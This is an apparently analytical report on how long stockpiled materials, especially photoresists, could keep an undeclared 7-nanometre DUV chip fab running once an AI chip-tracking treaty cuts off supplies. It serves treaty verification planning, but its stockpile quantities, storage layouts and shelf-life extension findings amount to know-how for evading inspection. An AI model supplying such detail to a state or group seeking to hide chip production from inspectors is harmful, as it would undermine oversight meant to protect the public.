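# How long stockpiled materials could keep an undeclared semiconductor fab running

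## Undeclared fabs and the inputs they need

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Some fabs make chips for cars and washing machines, and a few make AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. Every fab needs a steady supply of very pure chemicals, gases, blank wafers and replacement parts. If that supply stops, the fab can keep running on its stockpiles for a while, and this report examines how long.

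Undeclared fabs matter because several proposals for international limits on AI rely on tracking chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories and so are easier to count than algorithms or data. According to a United Nations brief (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which governments would register every sizeable cluster of AI chips, and inspectors would follow each new chip from the fab to a monitored data centre. The register would stay accurate only if every new chip were recorded, so the draft extends monitoring to fabs and key inputs to chip production.

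An undeclared fab is one that a party to the agreement has not reported and that inspectors do not monitor. Cameras and chip counts in declared fabs would not reveal it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nuclear safeguards designed around declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. To find secret fabs, he suggests looking for hidden construction, inspecting suspicious sites at short notice and monitoring what fab suppliers sell. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper, also lists controls on materials such as silicon wafers. But monitoring sales helps only while the fab has to buy, and a state that stockpiled supplies before the agreement took effect would not need to place a suspicious order until an essential input ran out or went bad.

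### How a fab processes a wafer

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, most of which belong to a short cycle that the fab repeats for each layer. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) explains this cycle plainly. The fab starts with a polished silicon wafer, 300 millimetres across in modern plants. It builds transistors on the surface, then stacks layers of metal wiring and insulation on top, always processing the whole wafer at once.

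A layer usually begins with deposition, in which a machine covers the wafer with a thin film. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid behind. In physical vapour deposition, the machine knocks atoms off a block of metal, called the target, and they settle on the wafer. Deposition therefore uses up gases and metal targets. For some films, a furnace instead grows an oxide by reacting the wafer's silicon with oxygen or steam.

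The fab then patterns the film. A machine drips photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, onto the spinning wafer, which spreads it into an even coat. Much of the liquid flies off the edge, so the fab buys far more photoresist than stays on the wafers. The photoresist often sits on another coating that suppresses reflections.

Next, a lithography machine exposes the photoresist by shining ultraviolet light through a photomask, a stencil-like plate that carries the pattern for this one layer. The light changes how easily the photoresist dissolves where it lands. Each mask can print thousands of wafers, so exposure consumes little besides the gas mixture inside the laser that produces the light. A liquid developer then dissolves part of the photoresist, leaving gaps in the coat.

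Etching cuts the film away through those gaps. Advanced fabs do most of this with plasma, an electrically excited gas, though some steps use liquid chemicals. *ForgetMeNot*, a 2025 study of fluorinated chemicals in chip making, describes how plasma etching relies on fluorinated gases to remove material precisely without harming the silicon. The plasma also wears away exposed parts inside the etching machine.

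Afterwards the fab strips off the remaining photoresist and cleans the wafer. It repeats the cleaning throughout production because a stray particle can ruin a chip. Cleaning uses acids, other liquid chemicals and large amounts of ultrapure water.

Two further steps depend on the design. Ion implantation shoots atoms of another element into the silicon to change its electrical behaviour, using small amounts of gas or solid source material. Heating the wafer afterwards repairs the damage to the crystal. Chemical mechanical planarization, or polishing, flattens the surface for the next pattern, because depositing and etching leave it uneven. It presses the wafer against a rotating pad in a slurry, a liquid containing fine abrasive particles, which uses up slurry and wears out pads.

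The cycle then repeats for the next film, and the number of repeats depends heavily on the fab's lithography machines. The most advanced ones use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and can print very fine lines in one pass. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light for their finest work. For lines too fine to print directly with this light, a fab splits one layer's pattern over several rounds of deposition, exposure and etching, a technique called multiple patterning. A fab without EUV machines can still make dense chips this way, but it uses more photoresist, gas and cleaning liquid on each wafer.

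### Four groups of inputs

Someone planning a stockpile needs to know how each input behaves in storage more than what it does to the wafer. The inputs fall into four groups according to their storage behavior.

| Group | Examples | What ends the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Materials that age in storage | Photoresist and the coatings beneath it, polishing slurries, some cleaning liquids | Spoilage, however large the stock |
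| Materials that keep for years | Many process gases in sealed cylinders, metal targets, probably silicon wafers in sealed boxes | The amount bought beforehand |
| Utilities made on site | Ultrapure water, nitrogen, compressed air | Loss of power or raw water, or a breakdown in the plant that makes them |
| Machine parts that wear out | Rings and liners in etching chambers, seals, pumps, laser components, polishing pads | The number of spares, and luck |

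A state can buy three years' worth of a material that keeps, such as a stable gas, at the risk that somebody notices the order. If a photoresist expires after one year, buying more of it will not on its own make the supply last three. The state would also have to store the photoresist better or accept poorer results from old stock.

A fab can separate its own nitrogen from air and purify its own water. It then depends on parts for the equipment that does this, including filters, membranes and compressors.

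The need for some spare parts is harder to predict than the need for anything else on the list. A fab uses chemicals at a fairly steady rate for each wafer, so a manager can predict when the tank will be empty. Some parts wear just as predictably, but a pump or a laser component may last for years or fail next week. The effect of a failure also depends on how many machines of the affected type the fab has. One failure among ten similar etching machines reduces output somewhat, but if only one machine can do a given step, its failure stops every wafer that needs that step.

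Some fab inputs are hard to classify as either durable or perishable. A wafer's polished surface can deteriorate even though the silicon beneath it does not, and helium leaks out of containers that would hold a heavier gas. Some deposition precursors are stable, while others slowly decompose. Storage life therefore has to be estimated separately for each of these materials.

### The reference fab

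How long a stockpile would last depends on the fab it supplies, so the estimates from here on are for one reference fab. It has 5,000 wafer starts per month, where a wafer start is one blank wafer entering production. It makes 7-nanometre-class chips on 300 mm wafers, using only deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. "7-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing technology. Grunewald and Phenicie explain that such labels long ago stopped matching any physical dimension on the chip.

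A plant of that kind could matter for AI. The trade-press article Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports an estimate from CSIS, a Washington think tank, that 50,000 wafers a month would give 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips at a yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) of 20%. That is 8 finished chips per wafer, or about 40,000 a month for the reference fab. The yield figure dates from before the end of 2025 and may now be too low, though a hidden plant with a new crew could easily do worse. Only the order of magnitude matters here. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, used about 25,000 chips. Scher and colleagues want monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even if each chip from the hidden plant had only a tenth of an H100's performance,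 one month's output would match 250 clusters of that size.

These numbers count only the main processor. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory chips that feed the processor data, and a plant to package the two together. Memory and packaging have separate supply chains, which a violator would also have to hide or replace with stockpiles. How long the fab could keep running is therefore an upper limit on how long the whole secret programme could produce finished chips without outside help.

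The reference fab's output of 5,000 wafers a month is modest but realistic. It is less than half a percent of TSMC's output across all processes, which Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts at around 1.3 million wafers a month. It is a larger share of China's advanced capacity, though estimates of that capacity vary widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who put current output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, to reach 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and called that conservative. The closest real match is a line at another Chinese manufacturer, Huali, which plans to start 7-nanometre production with a few thousand wafers a month, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production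 as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*.

The reason to choose a DUV process is that EUV machines would be very hard to obtain in secret. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them, and none has gone to China. SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process, which doesn't use EUV, reached volume production in 2023. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that Huawei's latest Ascend chips are made with an enhanced version of it. DUV machines are easier to obtain. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get around American restrictions and buy them.

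Asking how long a stockpile could keep a fab running makes the big assumption that the machines are already in place. IAPS estimates that equipment accounts for 70 to 80% of the $10–20 billion that a new fab costs, and Grunewald and Phenicie report that construction takes about three years and some 6,000 workers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because of the size and complexity required. If they are right, stockpiles matter only if a state equips a plant before an agreement exists, while buying machines is still legal, or converts a fab and leaves it off its declaration. The reference fab is such a plant, with its machines running, its photomasks made and its engineers trained on the day deliveries stop.

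### The limiting input

A fab's endurance is the number of months it can run after its last outside delivery. Endurance is set by the limiting input, which is the first indispensable input to run out or spoil. The total size of the stockpile is a poor guide to endurance because the steps in the production cycle depend on one another. A wafer that has been through deposition is scrap if there is no photoresist for it, whatever else is in the warehouse.

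Suppose, using invented figures, that a fab has stored enough wafers to last 48 months, etching gases for 60 and spare parts for 30. Its slurry stays usable for 18 months and its photoresist for 12. The fab could then run for 12 months. Buying twice as much of everything would not extend this, because the extra photoresist would spoil on the same date. If better cold storage kept the photoresist usable for 24 months, the fab could run for 18, until the slurry spoiled. Running the fab at half speed would make the gases last 120 months, but the photoresist would still spoil after 12.

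How long a stockpile could keep the fab running depends heavily on which inputs are indispensable. An input is dispensable if the state can make it at home, out of inspectors' sight, or if it has a tolerable substitute and the fab's engineers have time for requalification, the testing that a changed material goes through before the fab accepts it for production. A state that also runs declared fabs might send them its ageing stock and take fresh material in return. Spoilage would then hardly limit how long the undeclared fab could run.

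Materials usually spoil gradually. Old photoresist tends to print worse before it stops printing, which lowers the fab's yield. A commercial manufacturer would discard it when the supplier's guarantee lapsed, since a lost batch of wafers costs far more than the chemical. An operator who needs AI chips and cannot reorder might accept half the usual yield. A material's usable life, the period for which it still gives an acceptable yield, therefore depends partly on how low a yield the operator will accept, and for a hidden fab it could extend well past the date on the label.

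## Material used per wafer and the bulk of a year's supply

The size of a stockpile depends on each material's consumption rate, which is the amount used per wafer multiplied by wafer starts per month. A blank 300 mm wafer weighs 128 grams, but the reference fab probably uses about 200 kilograms of chemicals and seven tonnes of purified water to turn it into chips.

Chipmakers keep their recipes secret. Processing a wafer takes over 1,000 steps and about 300 chemicals, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks. The public numbers come from environmental studies, company sustainability reports and talks by suppliers, and most of them describe a different process from the reference fab's. Detailed inventories exist for older processes. *A Hybrid Life Cycle Inventory of Nano-Scale Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Krishnan, Boyd and colleagues, 2008) covers 195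 steps in making a 130-nanometre processor, and *Life-cycle Assessment of Semiconductors* (Boyd, 2009) gives per-wafer inventories for seven generations, the newest at 45 nanometres. A 7-nanometre process is several generations newer, so the per-wafer figures below are this report's own estimates, based on the closest public numbers, and a few are assumptions.

### Counting by mask layer

The most useful unit for measuring material use per wafer is the mask layer, which is one pass of a wafer through lithography with one photomask. Each pass involves coating the wafer with photoresist, developing the resist, usually etching at least once, and some cleaning, so material use rises roughly in proportion to the number of passes. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives water use and waste per mask layer. In 2025 the company used 153.3 litres of tap water per mask layer on a 300 mm wafer, or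 122.3 litres excluding its newly built fabs.

TSMC does not give the average number of mask layers on its wafers, but its totals allow an estimate. It used 127.1 million cubic metres of water in 2025, at 153.3 litres per mask layer, which implies about 830 million layers. Its waste figures imply about 828 million, since fabs in Taiwan sent out 805,000 tonnes at 1.08 kilograms per layer and overseas fabs sent out 97,000 tonnes at 1.17. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) puts TSMC's capacity at more than 16 million wafers in 2024, so the average wafer goes through roughly 50 mask layers. This number is approximate because the years do not match and capacity is not the same as output.

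That average covers everything TSMC makes, including old and simple chips. A 7-nanometre-class process without EUV would be well above it. The estimates here assume 80 mask layers, which is a round-number guess, not a published count. Photoresist and developer use scales directly with the number of layers.

The number of polishing layers and the use of ultrapure water also rise with each generation. Semiconductor Digest's *CMP slurry optimization for advanced nodes* lists 12 polishing layers at 45 nanometres and 22 to 28 at 7 nanometres. Ultrapure water use rose from 6 litres per square centimetre of wafer at 28 nanometres to 14 litres at 3 nanometres, according to an analysis by imec, a Belgian chip research centre, quoted in Benner (2024), *Reducing CMP Process Mass Intensity*.

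### What multiple patterning adds

EUV light can print a fine layer in one exposure. A fab using DUV light can reach a similar density in two ways, which it can combine.

In the first method, engineers split the pattern between two or three masks so that the lines on each are far enough apart to print. The fab repeats every step from coating to cleaning for each mask, so that layer uses two or three times as much photoresist, undercoat, developer and etching gas.

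The second way needs fewer exposures. The fab prints one set of widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow lines in place of each. Repeating these steps gives four. This saves photoresist but uses more deposition gas and etching gas, and it can only make regular parallel lines. The fab still needs further exposures, which use more photoresist, to cut the lines where the circuit requires a gap.

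Suppose a chip has 50 ordinary layers and 10 very fine ones (these counts are invented). With EUV, printing it takes 60 exposures. If each fine layer instead takes three DUV exposures, the total rises to 80, and the fab uses a third more photoresist per wafer. The wafer holds the same number of chips, so photoresist per chip also rises by a third. The increase per working chip is larger, because each added step can ruin more chips and waste the materials already used on them.

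Direct measurements of this penalty in litres and kilograms are scarce. imec (2025) modelled a 7-nanometre process with and without EUV in its virtual fab, a computer model of a high-volume factory, and found that the EUV version used significantly less energy per wafer. Emily Gallagher, an imec researcher quoted in Semiconductor Digest, links the saving in emissions to the complex multiple patterning that EUV avoids between the 10- and 5-nanometre generations. These findings concern energy and emissions, but they are relevant to materials because EUV saves energy mainly by removing steps, most of which also consume chemicals or gases.

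### Estimates for each material

**Photoresist and undercoats.** Older teaching slides by Peterson give about 5 millilitres per coat for a thick film on a 200 mm wafer. Thin modern resists need far less, down to about half a millilitre when dispensed carefully through narrow nozzles. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so the reference fab would use roughly 1 to 11 millilitres per coat. At an assumed 2 millilitres, 80 coats use 0.16 litres of photoresist per wafer. The undercoats are assumed to use another 0.16 litres, although the finest layers may need two undercoats.

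**Developer.** A puddle of developer one millimetre deep over a 300 mm wafer holds 71 millilitres, so 80 puddles use 5.7 litres per wafer. The usual developer is 2.38% tetramethylammonium hydroxide in water, but suppliers also sell a 25% solution. A fab that dilutes this concentrate with its own water needs to store 0.54 litres of it per wafer.

**Process gases.** This is the weakest of the estimates. Cleaning a deposition chamber after one glass film can take about 8 grams of nitrogen trifluoride per wafer, more than ten times the weight of the silane that made the film. Forty such films would use 320 grams. Etching gases can be estimated roughly from emissions. At 130 nanometres, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that the gases leaving the process chambers, before any treatment, had the warming effect of 61 kilograms of carbon per wafer, or about 220 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If those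 gases were all carbon tetrafluoride, which warms roughly 7,000 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, they would weigh about 30 grams. A fab uses more gas than escapes unreacted, and a 7-nanometre process has many more etches, so 150 grams seems a fair allowance. Silane, ammonia, nitrous oxide, chlorine and the rest might add half a kilogram. The table uses 1 kilogram in all, though the true figure could be half or three times that. It excludes helium, argon and hydrogen, which fabs buy in bulk.

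**Slurry.** Benner assumes 41 polishing passes at 0.3 litres each, or 12.3 litres per wafer. His talk promoted a device that saves slurry, which gave him a reason to choose a high number. GlobalFoundries (2014), an American chipmaker, counted 18 to 20 polishing steps for processes below 14 nanometres, or about 6 litres per wafer at the same 0.3 litres each. The counts differ partly because Benner counts passes and GlobalFoundries counts steps, and a single layer can take more than one pass. Benner also puts slurry at 20% of a fab's chemicals. That would be about 42 kilograms per wafer if he meant 20% by weight, but it seems likelier that he meant 20% of cost. The table uses his 12.3 litres.

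**Acids, peroxide and solvents.** Benner gives 210 kilograms of liquid input per wafer without water and 3,487 kilograms with it, but does not name the process. The water comes to about 4.6 litres per square centimetre of wafer, which is less than imec's figure for 28 nanometres. The 210 kilograms are therefore probably for a simpler wafer than the reference fab's, which could need more.

TSMC's waste figures suggest the opposite. The company produced 1.34 million tonnes of waste in 2025, or 1.6 kilograms per mask layer by the count above, which comes to about 130 kilograms for a wafer with 80 layers. Waste is an imperfect guide to input, because some chemicals leave with the wastewater and some of the waste is sludge from treating it. Still, the two figures differ by less than a factor of two, so the table keeps Benner's.

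In imec's simulation of a 2-nanometre process, wet processing, the cleaning and etching of wafers with liquids, accounts for about half of all chemical use. Half of the 210 kilograms is 105 kilograms, which the table lists as acids, hydrogen peroxide and ammonia. Subtracting slurry, developer and coatings from the other half leaves about 85 kilograms for solvents and other liquids. That probably overstates solvents, because wet processing uses some too, but it hardly changes the total that has to go into tanks.

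**Ultrapure water.** Ten litres per square centimetre, or 7,100 litres per wafer, is midway between imec's figures for 28 and 3 nanometres. TSMC's established fabs would use about 9,800 litres of tap water per wafer for 80 mask layers. Singapore's water agency, PUB (2021), found that 73% of the water used in wafer fabs and semiconductor plants goes to the process itself, and most of the rest to cooling towers and scrubbers. Applying that share to TSMC's tap water also gives about 7,100 litres. The agreement is partly luck, since TSMC also reused 2.5 times as much water as it drew from the mains.

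### The stockpile in containers

At 5,000 wafers a month, the reference fab uses 60,000 wafers a year, which arrive in 2,400 shipping boxes of 25. The table gives the same calculation for the other materials and for a smaller fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month. The entries are this report's own calculations from the estimates above, rounded. They assume bottles of 3.8 litres, drums of 200 litres, gas cylinders that hold 20 kilograms, plastic totes of one cubic metre and tanks of 200 cubic metres. Weights exclude packaging.

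| Material | Per wafer | 5,000 a month, 12 months | 5,000 a month, 24 months | 1,000 a month, 12 months | 1,000 a month, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | 128 g | 7.7 t, 120 m³, 2,400 boxes | 15 t, 240 m³, 4,800 boxes | 1.5 t, 24 m³, 480 boxes | 3.1 t, 48 m³, 960 boxes |
| Photoresist | 0.16 L | 10 t, 10 m³, 2,500 bottles | 19 t, 19 m³, 5,100 bottles | 1.9 t, 1.9 m³, 510 bottles | 3.8 t, 3.8 m³, 1,000 bottles |
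| Undercoats | 0.16 L | 10 t, 10 m³, 2,500 bottles | 19 t, 19 m³, 5,100 bottles | 1.9 t, 1.9 m³, 510 bottles | 3.8 t, 3.8 m³, 1,000 bottles |
| Developer concentrate | 0.54 L | 32 t, 32 m³, 160 drums | 65 t, 65 m³, 320 drums | 6.5 t, 6.5 m³, 32 drums | 13 t, 13 m³, 65 drums |
| Process gases in cylinders | 1 kg | 60 t, 150 m³, 3,000 cylinders | 120 t, 300 m³, 6,000 cylinders | 12 t, 30 m³, 600 cylinders | 24 t, 60 m³, 1,200 cylinders |
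| Polishing slurry | 12.3 L | 740 t, 740 m³, 740 totes | 1,500 t, 1,500 m³, 1,500 totes | 150 t, 150 m³, 150 totes | 300 t, 300 m³, 300 totes |
| Acids, peroxide, ammonia | 105 kg | 6,300 t, 4,500 m³, 23 tanks | 12,600 t, 9,000 m³, 45 tanks | 1,260 t, 900 m³, 5 tanks | 2,520 t, 1,800 m³, 9 tanks |
| Solvents and other liquids | 85 kg | 5,100 t, 6,000 m³, 30 tanks | 10,200 t, 12,000 m³, 60 tanks | 1,020 t, 1,200 m³, 6 tanks | 2,040 t, 2,400 m³, 12 tanks |
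| Ultrapure water | 7,100 L | 420,000 m³, made on site | 850,000 m³, made on site | 85,000 m³, made on site | 170,000 m³, made on site |

Stocks of photoresist, undercoats, developer concentrate and blank wafers would each fit in a room. At 100 bottles to a pallet, the reference fab's two-year supply of photoresist fills 51 pallets, which two lorries could deliver. On racks three pallets high, the photoresist and undercoats together would need a cold room of about 100 square metres. Two years of wafers, at 20 boxes to a pallet, fill 240 pallets and would fit in a clean, dry store of about 200 square metres. If photoresist use were at the top of the range, about 11 millilitres a coat, the two-year stock would grow to some 28,000 bottles and need a small warehouse.

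Gases and slurry need a warehouse. Six thousand upright cylinders take up perhaps 1,200 square metres, including aisles. Totes of slurry, stacked two high, might need another 2,000 square metres, for a total of less than half a football pitch. The operator would have to store flammable gases apart from oxidising gases.

The acids and solvents need a tank farm. A two-year supply for the reference fab is about 23,000 tonnes, which would fill 105 tanks and take about 1,140 deliveries by 20-tonne road tanker. The same liquids would fill 105,000 drums. The smaller fab would need 21 tanks and about 230 tanker loads for two years. Even if the estimate for these liquids were double the true amount, the reference fab would need more than 50 tanks. A state might therefore prefer to stockpile less of them and purify ordinary industrial acid itself, if it had the plant to do so.

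The reference fab would not need a stockpile of water, because it could draw its supply from a river or the mains. It would use about 1,200 cubic metres a day, or half an Olympic swimming pool, compared with the 38,000 cubic metres a day that *Expert Assessment* gives for a single large fab. The table does not count the materials used to purify the water, which at TSMC include hydrochloric acid, sodium hydroxide and activated carbon.

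The materials used in the smallest amounts by weight also tend to be the most specialised. Krishnan and colleagues put the price of semiconductor specialty chemicals at 10 to 100 dollars a kilogram, against about one dollar for bulk chemicals. The table also condenses a long list of materials. Most of the 300 or so chemicals used in wafer processing would add almost nothing to a stockpile's weight, but one of them could still be the limiting input.

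A plant a fifth of the size would probably use more than a fifth of some materials. A cleaning bath can expire after a set time whether it has treated 50 wafers or 500, and changing a bottle of photoresist wastes some of it regardless of how many wafers are waiting. The figures for the smaller fab are therefore probably too low, by an amount that depends on how busy its operators can keep the machines.

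### How far a fab could cut its use

These rates reflect what fabs use when they can reorder at any time. A fab with a fixed stock would have reason to use less, and some savings look large. Benner tested a device that sucks away spent slurry during polishing, and a 200 mm machine fitted with it removed material 13% faster with a third less slurry. In one etching step, imec cut the use of carbon tetrafluoride by 98% by feeding the gas in short pulses instead of a continuous flow. The pulsed process was slower, so imec went back to the ordinary method for the thickest layer.

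Savings across a whole fab have been smaller. TSMC ran 198 projects in 2025 to make its production machines less wasteful, and estimates that they avoided about 26,000 tonnes of waste, roughly 2% of its total. Reuse in chipmaking is also limited so far. TSMC and its suppliers now distil used isopropanol, a cleaning solvent, back to the purity that chipmaking requires, but chemicals recovered to that grade came to only 18,719 tonnes, or 1.4% of the company's waste. A hidden fab would have a stronger incentive to save and reuse materials than a chipmaker that can buy fresh solvent, but it would have to requalify each leaner recipe or recycled chemical, which uses up wafers and engineers' time.

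## Photoresists and other lithography chemicals

Two years' supply of photoresist for the reference fab would fit in a cold room, but it might not stay usable that long. A photoresist is a mixture of chemicals that react slowly with one another even in the dark, and suppliers mostly guarantee it for about a year or less. If it became unusable when the guarantee expired, the fab would stop after about a year.

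### What a photoresist contains

Fabs name photoresists after the light that exposes them. The i-line resists respond to light of 365 nanometres, KrF resists to 248 and ArF resists to 193. KrF and ArF stand for krypton fluoride and argon fluoride, the gases in the lasers. The reference fab would print its finest layers by ArF immersion and its coarser layers with KrF and i-line resists. In immersion, a film of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. The fab would not use EUV resists, but companies have published several storage tests on them that help in judging how well the others keep.

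An i-line resist contains a resin that dissolves in developer and a light-sensitive compound, usually a type called DNQ, that slows the dissolving. Light destroys the DNQ, so the exposed areas wash away.

KrF, ArF and most EUV resists are chemically amplified, meaning a little light sets off a much larger chemical change. *More is not always better* (2026) describes the usual ingredients. The main one is a polymer whose side groups keep it from dissolving until an acid removes them. A photoacid generator releases a strong acid when light hits it, and a quencher limits how far the acid spreads.

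After exposure, the fab bakes the wafer, and the heat lets the acid cut the protecting groups off the polymer. The reaction doesn't consume the acid, so one molecule can remove many groups. Polymer that has lost its protecting groups dissolves in the developer. The quencher neutralises acid that diffuses beyond the exposed area, which keeps the edge of the pattern sharp.

Active ingredients make up a small part of a bottle of photoresist. JSR Micro's *Material Safety Data Sheet* (2009) for one ArF resist lists 5–25% polymer and 0.1–3% photoacid generator, and most of the rest is solvent. A 3.8-litre bottle would therefore hold about 4 to 110 grams of the generator.

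Chemically amplified resists rely on a small amount of acid, so even trace contaminants can affect them. *Environmental Stability of 193 nm Single Layer Chemically Amplified Resists* (1999) describes how basic contaminants in the air deactivate the acid on a coated wafer between exposure and baking, which changes the width or shape of the printed features. Semiconductor Digest's *The impact of airborne molecular bases on DUV photoresists* identifies ammonia as one such contaminant. It can leave each line with an overhanging top, a fault called T-topping. Clean air and a short wait before baking prevent most of this damage, but they don't prevent slow reactions inside a sealed bottle.

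### How photoresist ages in the bottle

The photoacid generator decomposes slowly even without light. Losing generator makes the resist less sensitive, but the acid this releases uses up quencher and removes some of the polymer's protecting groups, which makes the resist more sensitive. In the tests described below that report whether sensitivity rose or fell, chemically amplified resists mostly became more sensitive with age.

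The quencher can also react with other ingredients. Depending on what those are, one earlier type of quencher could leave a resist far too sensitive after several weeks at room temperature, according to *Sulfonium Compound, Positive Resist Composition, and Resist Pattern Forming Process* (Inoue, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021), a patent from the Japanese supplier Shin-Etsu.

The polymer can also change. Its protecting groups can come off in the bottle, and the resist then starts to dissolve where no light has reached it. Some groups come off more easily than others, so the choice of group affects storage life. In the IBM patent *E-beam application to mask making using new improved KRS resist system* (2000), Bucchignano, Huang and colleagues claim a longer shelf life after switching to a different protecting group.

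Resist degradation first shows up on the wafer as a shift in dose, the amount of light needed to print a feature at the right size. Most of these resists are positive, meaning that the exposed parts wash away. If a positive resist has become too sensitive and the fab keeps its old dose, lines come out too narrow and holes too wide. If the resist has become less sensitive, small holes may not open at all. An engineer can correct either fault by changing the dose, but this doesn't help once the unexposed polymer has become soluble, because the developer then dissolves parts of the pattern that should stay.

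Particles are harder to correct for. MicroChemicals' *Storage and Handling of Photoresists and Ancillaries*, a guide from a German supplier, says that DNQ resists gradually form particles, especially when diluted. The coated film first looks rough, and later the particles clump together and leave cracks behind them. Filtering removes the particles but does not restore the resist, because they contain DNQ that it needs. In negative resists, whose exposed parts stay on the wafer, resin molecules can link together in storage. The resist then develops more slowly and may leave residue that is hard to strip. In a chip with lines 40 nanometres wide, a gel particle of similar size can join two lines or block a hole.

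Solvent loss is a minor problem. Sealed bottles in a stockpile should lose almost none. Losing 1% of the solvent noticeably thickens the liquid and the film it leaves, but MicroChemicals estimates that a bottle would have to be opened several hundred times, with all the air inside replaced each time, to lose that much. The fab could then spin the wafer faster to thin the film.

### Stated shelf lives

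A resist's expiry date marks the end of the period for which the supplier guarantees its composition, purity and behaviour under specified storage conditions. MicroChemicals points out that the resist changes continuously before and after that date. A very sensitive process may need its exposure dose changed before the resist expires, while a more tolerant one may work with resist far past its date.

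Most of the photoresists that MicroChemicals sells have a shelf life of 12 months from production, according to its *Overview of the possible critical shelf lifes for photoresists* (2021). Exceptions include AZ ECI 3007, an i-line resist that has a shelf life of nine months, and two other resists that have six. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* gives 12 or 13 months for its own resists and nine for a line that it distributes. Neither document gives a storage temperature for these figures, but MicroChemicals' storage guide recommends 5–10 °C for critical processes.

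Some of a resist's shelf life passes before the buyer receives it. MicroChemicals guarantees only three months of remaining life on delivery, partly because it makes some products in large batches several months apart. Kayaku guarantees six months on its own resists. In *Alternative distributor for SPR 955?* (2023), an email exchange among people who run university cleanrooms, a manager at Ohio State complains that a gallon of i-line resist arrived in June with an expiry date of 8 July. A state buying thousands of bottles could presumably insist on fresh batches, but it would probably still lose a month or two.

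Shelf-life figures for the resists that matter most to the reference fab are hard to find in public. DuPont's *ArF Immersion Contact Hole Resists* advertises low defect counts and good control of line width, but neither it nor JSR's leaflet for its EUV resists mentions shelf life. Suppliers probably give customers these figures in unpublished data sheets. A shelf life below six months would be awkward for suppliers and customers, since the resist has to last through shipping and the customer's tests before it reaches a wafer. The best guess for ArF immersion resists seems to be a shelf life similar to that of the older resists.

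### Tests on old photoresist

The evidence that resist stays usable past its expiry date comes mainly from university cleanrooms. In the same email exchange, Demis reports that internal tests found refrigerated resists still good at least a year after expiry. He recalled that the tests covered UV6 (a KrF resist), UVN30 and an i-line resist. Northfield, at the University of Ottawa, had a refrigerated jug of SPR 955, an i-line resist, that was a couple of years past its expiry date and "working fine". Neither gives line widths or defect counts, and university cleanrooms rarely need to make working chips with billions of transistors.

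Suppliers also extend their own expiry dates. Demis had received extension notices from the manufacturer. Kayaku offers extensions for eligible products, and says the American supplier Qnity may fill orders with material past its original shelf life if Qnity decides an extension is justified. An expiry date is therefore partly a commercial decision, because it has to hold for customers with very sensitive processes and for bottles that have sat on a warm loading dock.

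Laboratory tests give better numbers but cover shorter periods. For an IBM patent, *Controlled Aging of Photoresists for Faster Photospeed*, MacDowell and Puttlitz (2003) kept five commercial KrF resists in air at 25 °C and at 30 °C and measured the change in required exposure dose five times over 177 days. By the end, the resists at 25 °C needed about 4 to 9% less light than fresh resist, and those at 30 °C about 9 to 25% less. Between day 120 and day 177, the shift changed by less than two percentage points in nine of the ten samples, which suggests that the drift was levelling off, although the measurements stop there.

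IBM wanted to age resist on purpose because aging makes it more sensitive, which reduces the exposure needed and saves money. MacDowell and Puttlitz claim that aged resist performed as well as fresh, but their patent gives no line widths or defect counts to support this. The patent does show that a KrF resist can remain usable after months of warmth if the fab adjusts the dose.

Inoue and colleagues stored resists designed for EUV and electron-beam exposure at 23 °C for six months. The required dose fell by less than 3% for all 38 mixtures that used Shin-Etsu's new quencher, and changed by 3% or more for three comparison mixtures. The older quencher in those three had reacted with a fluorinated polymer, since it was stable in a mixture without that polymer. Shin-Etsu was promoting its own product, and the dose test used lines 200 nanometres wide. Still, the comparison shows that storage life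 depends on the recipe, so a state that tested several resists beforehand could choose a stable one.

*Method for Producing Radiation-Sensitive Resin Composition* (2022), a patent application, reports the closest public test to the reference fab's finest layers. The test used an ArF immersion machine to print 45-nanometre holes with fresh resist and with resist stored for three months at room temperature. It covered 16 ArF resists, each made by at least three methods. When the ingredients were mixed in ordinary air, the dose needed to print the holes shifted by at least 0.6 millijoules per square centimetre for every resist. When they were mixed under inert gas with tighter control of moisture, the shift was below 0.2 for every resist. With a third method, most shifts were between 0.4 and 0.6. The results followed the same pattern for 17 EUV resists printing 28-nanometre holes. At an assumed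 dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a shift of 0.6 is 2%, which a fab could easily correct.

The inventors attribute the instability to water and oxygen that get into the resist during mixing. The resists mixed in air contained about 0.11 to 0.13% water, compared with 0.04 to 0.05% in the stable ones. How long a stockpile lasts could therefore depend on how the supplier mixed the resist, which a buyer cannot tell from the label.

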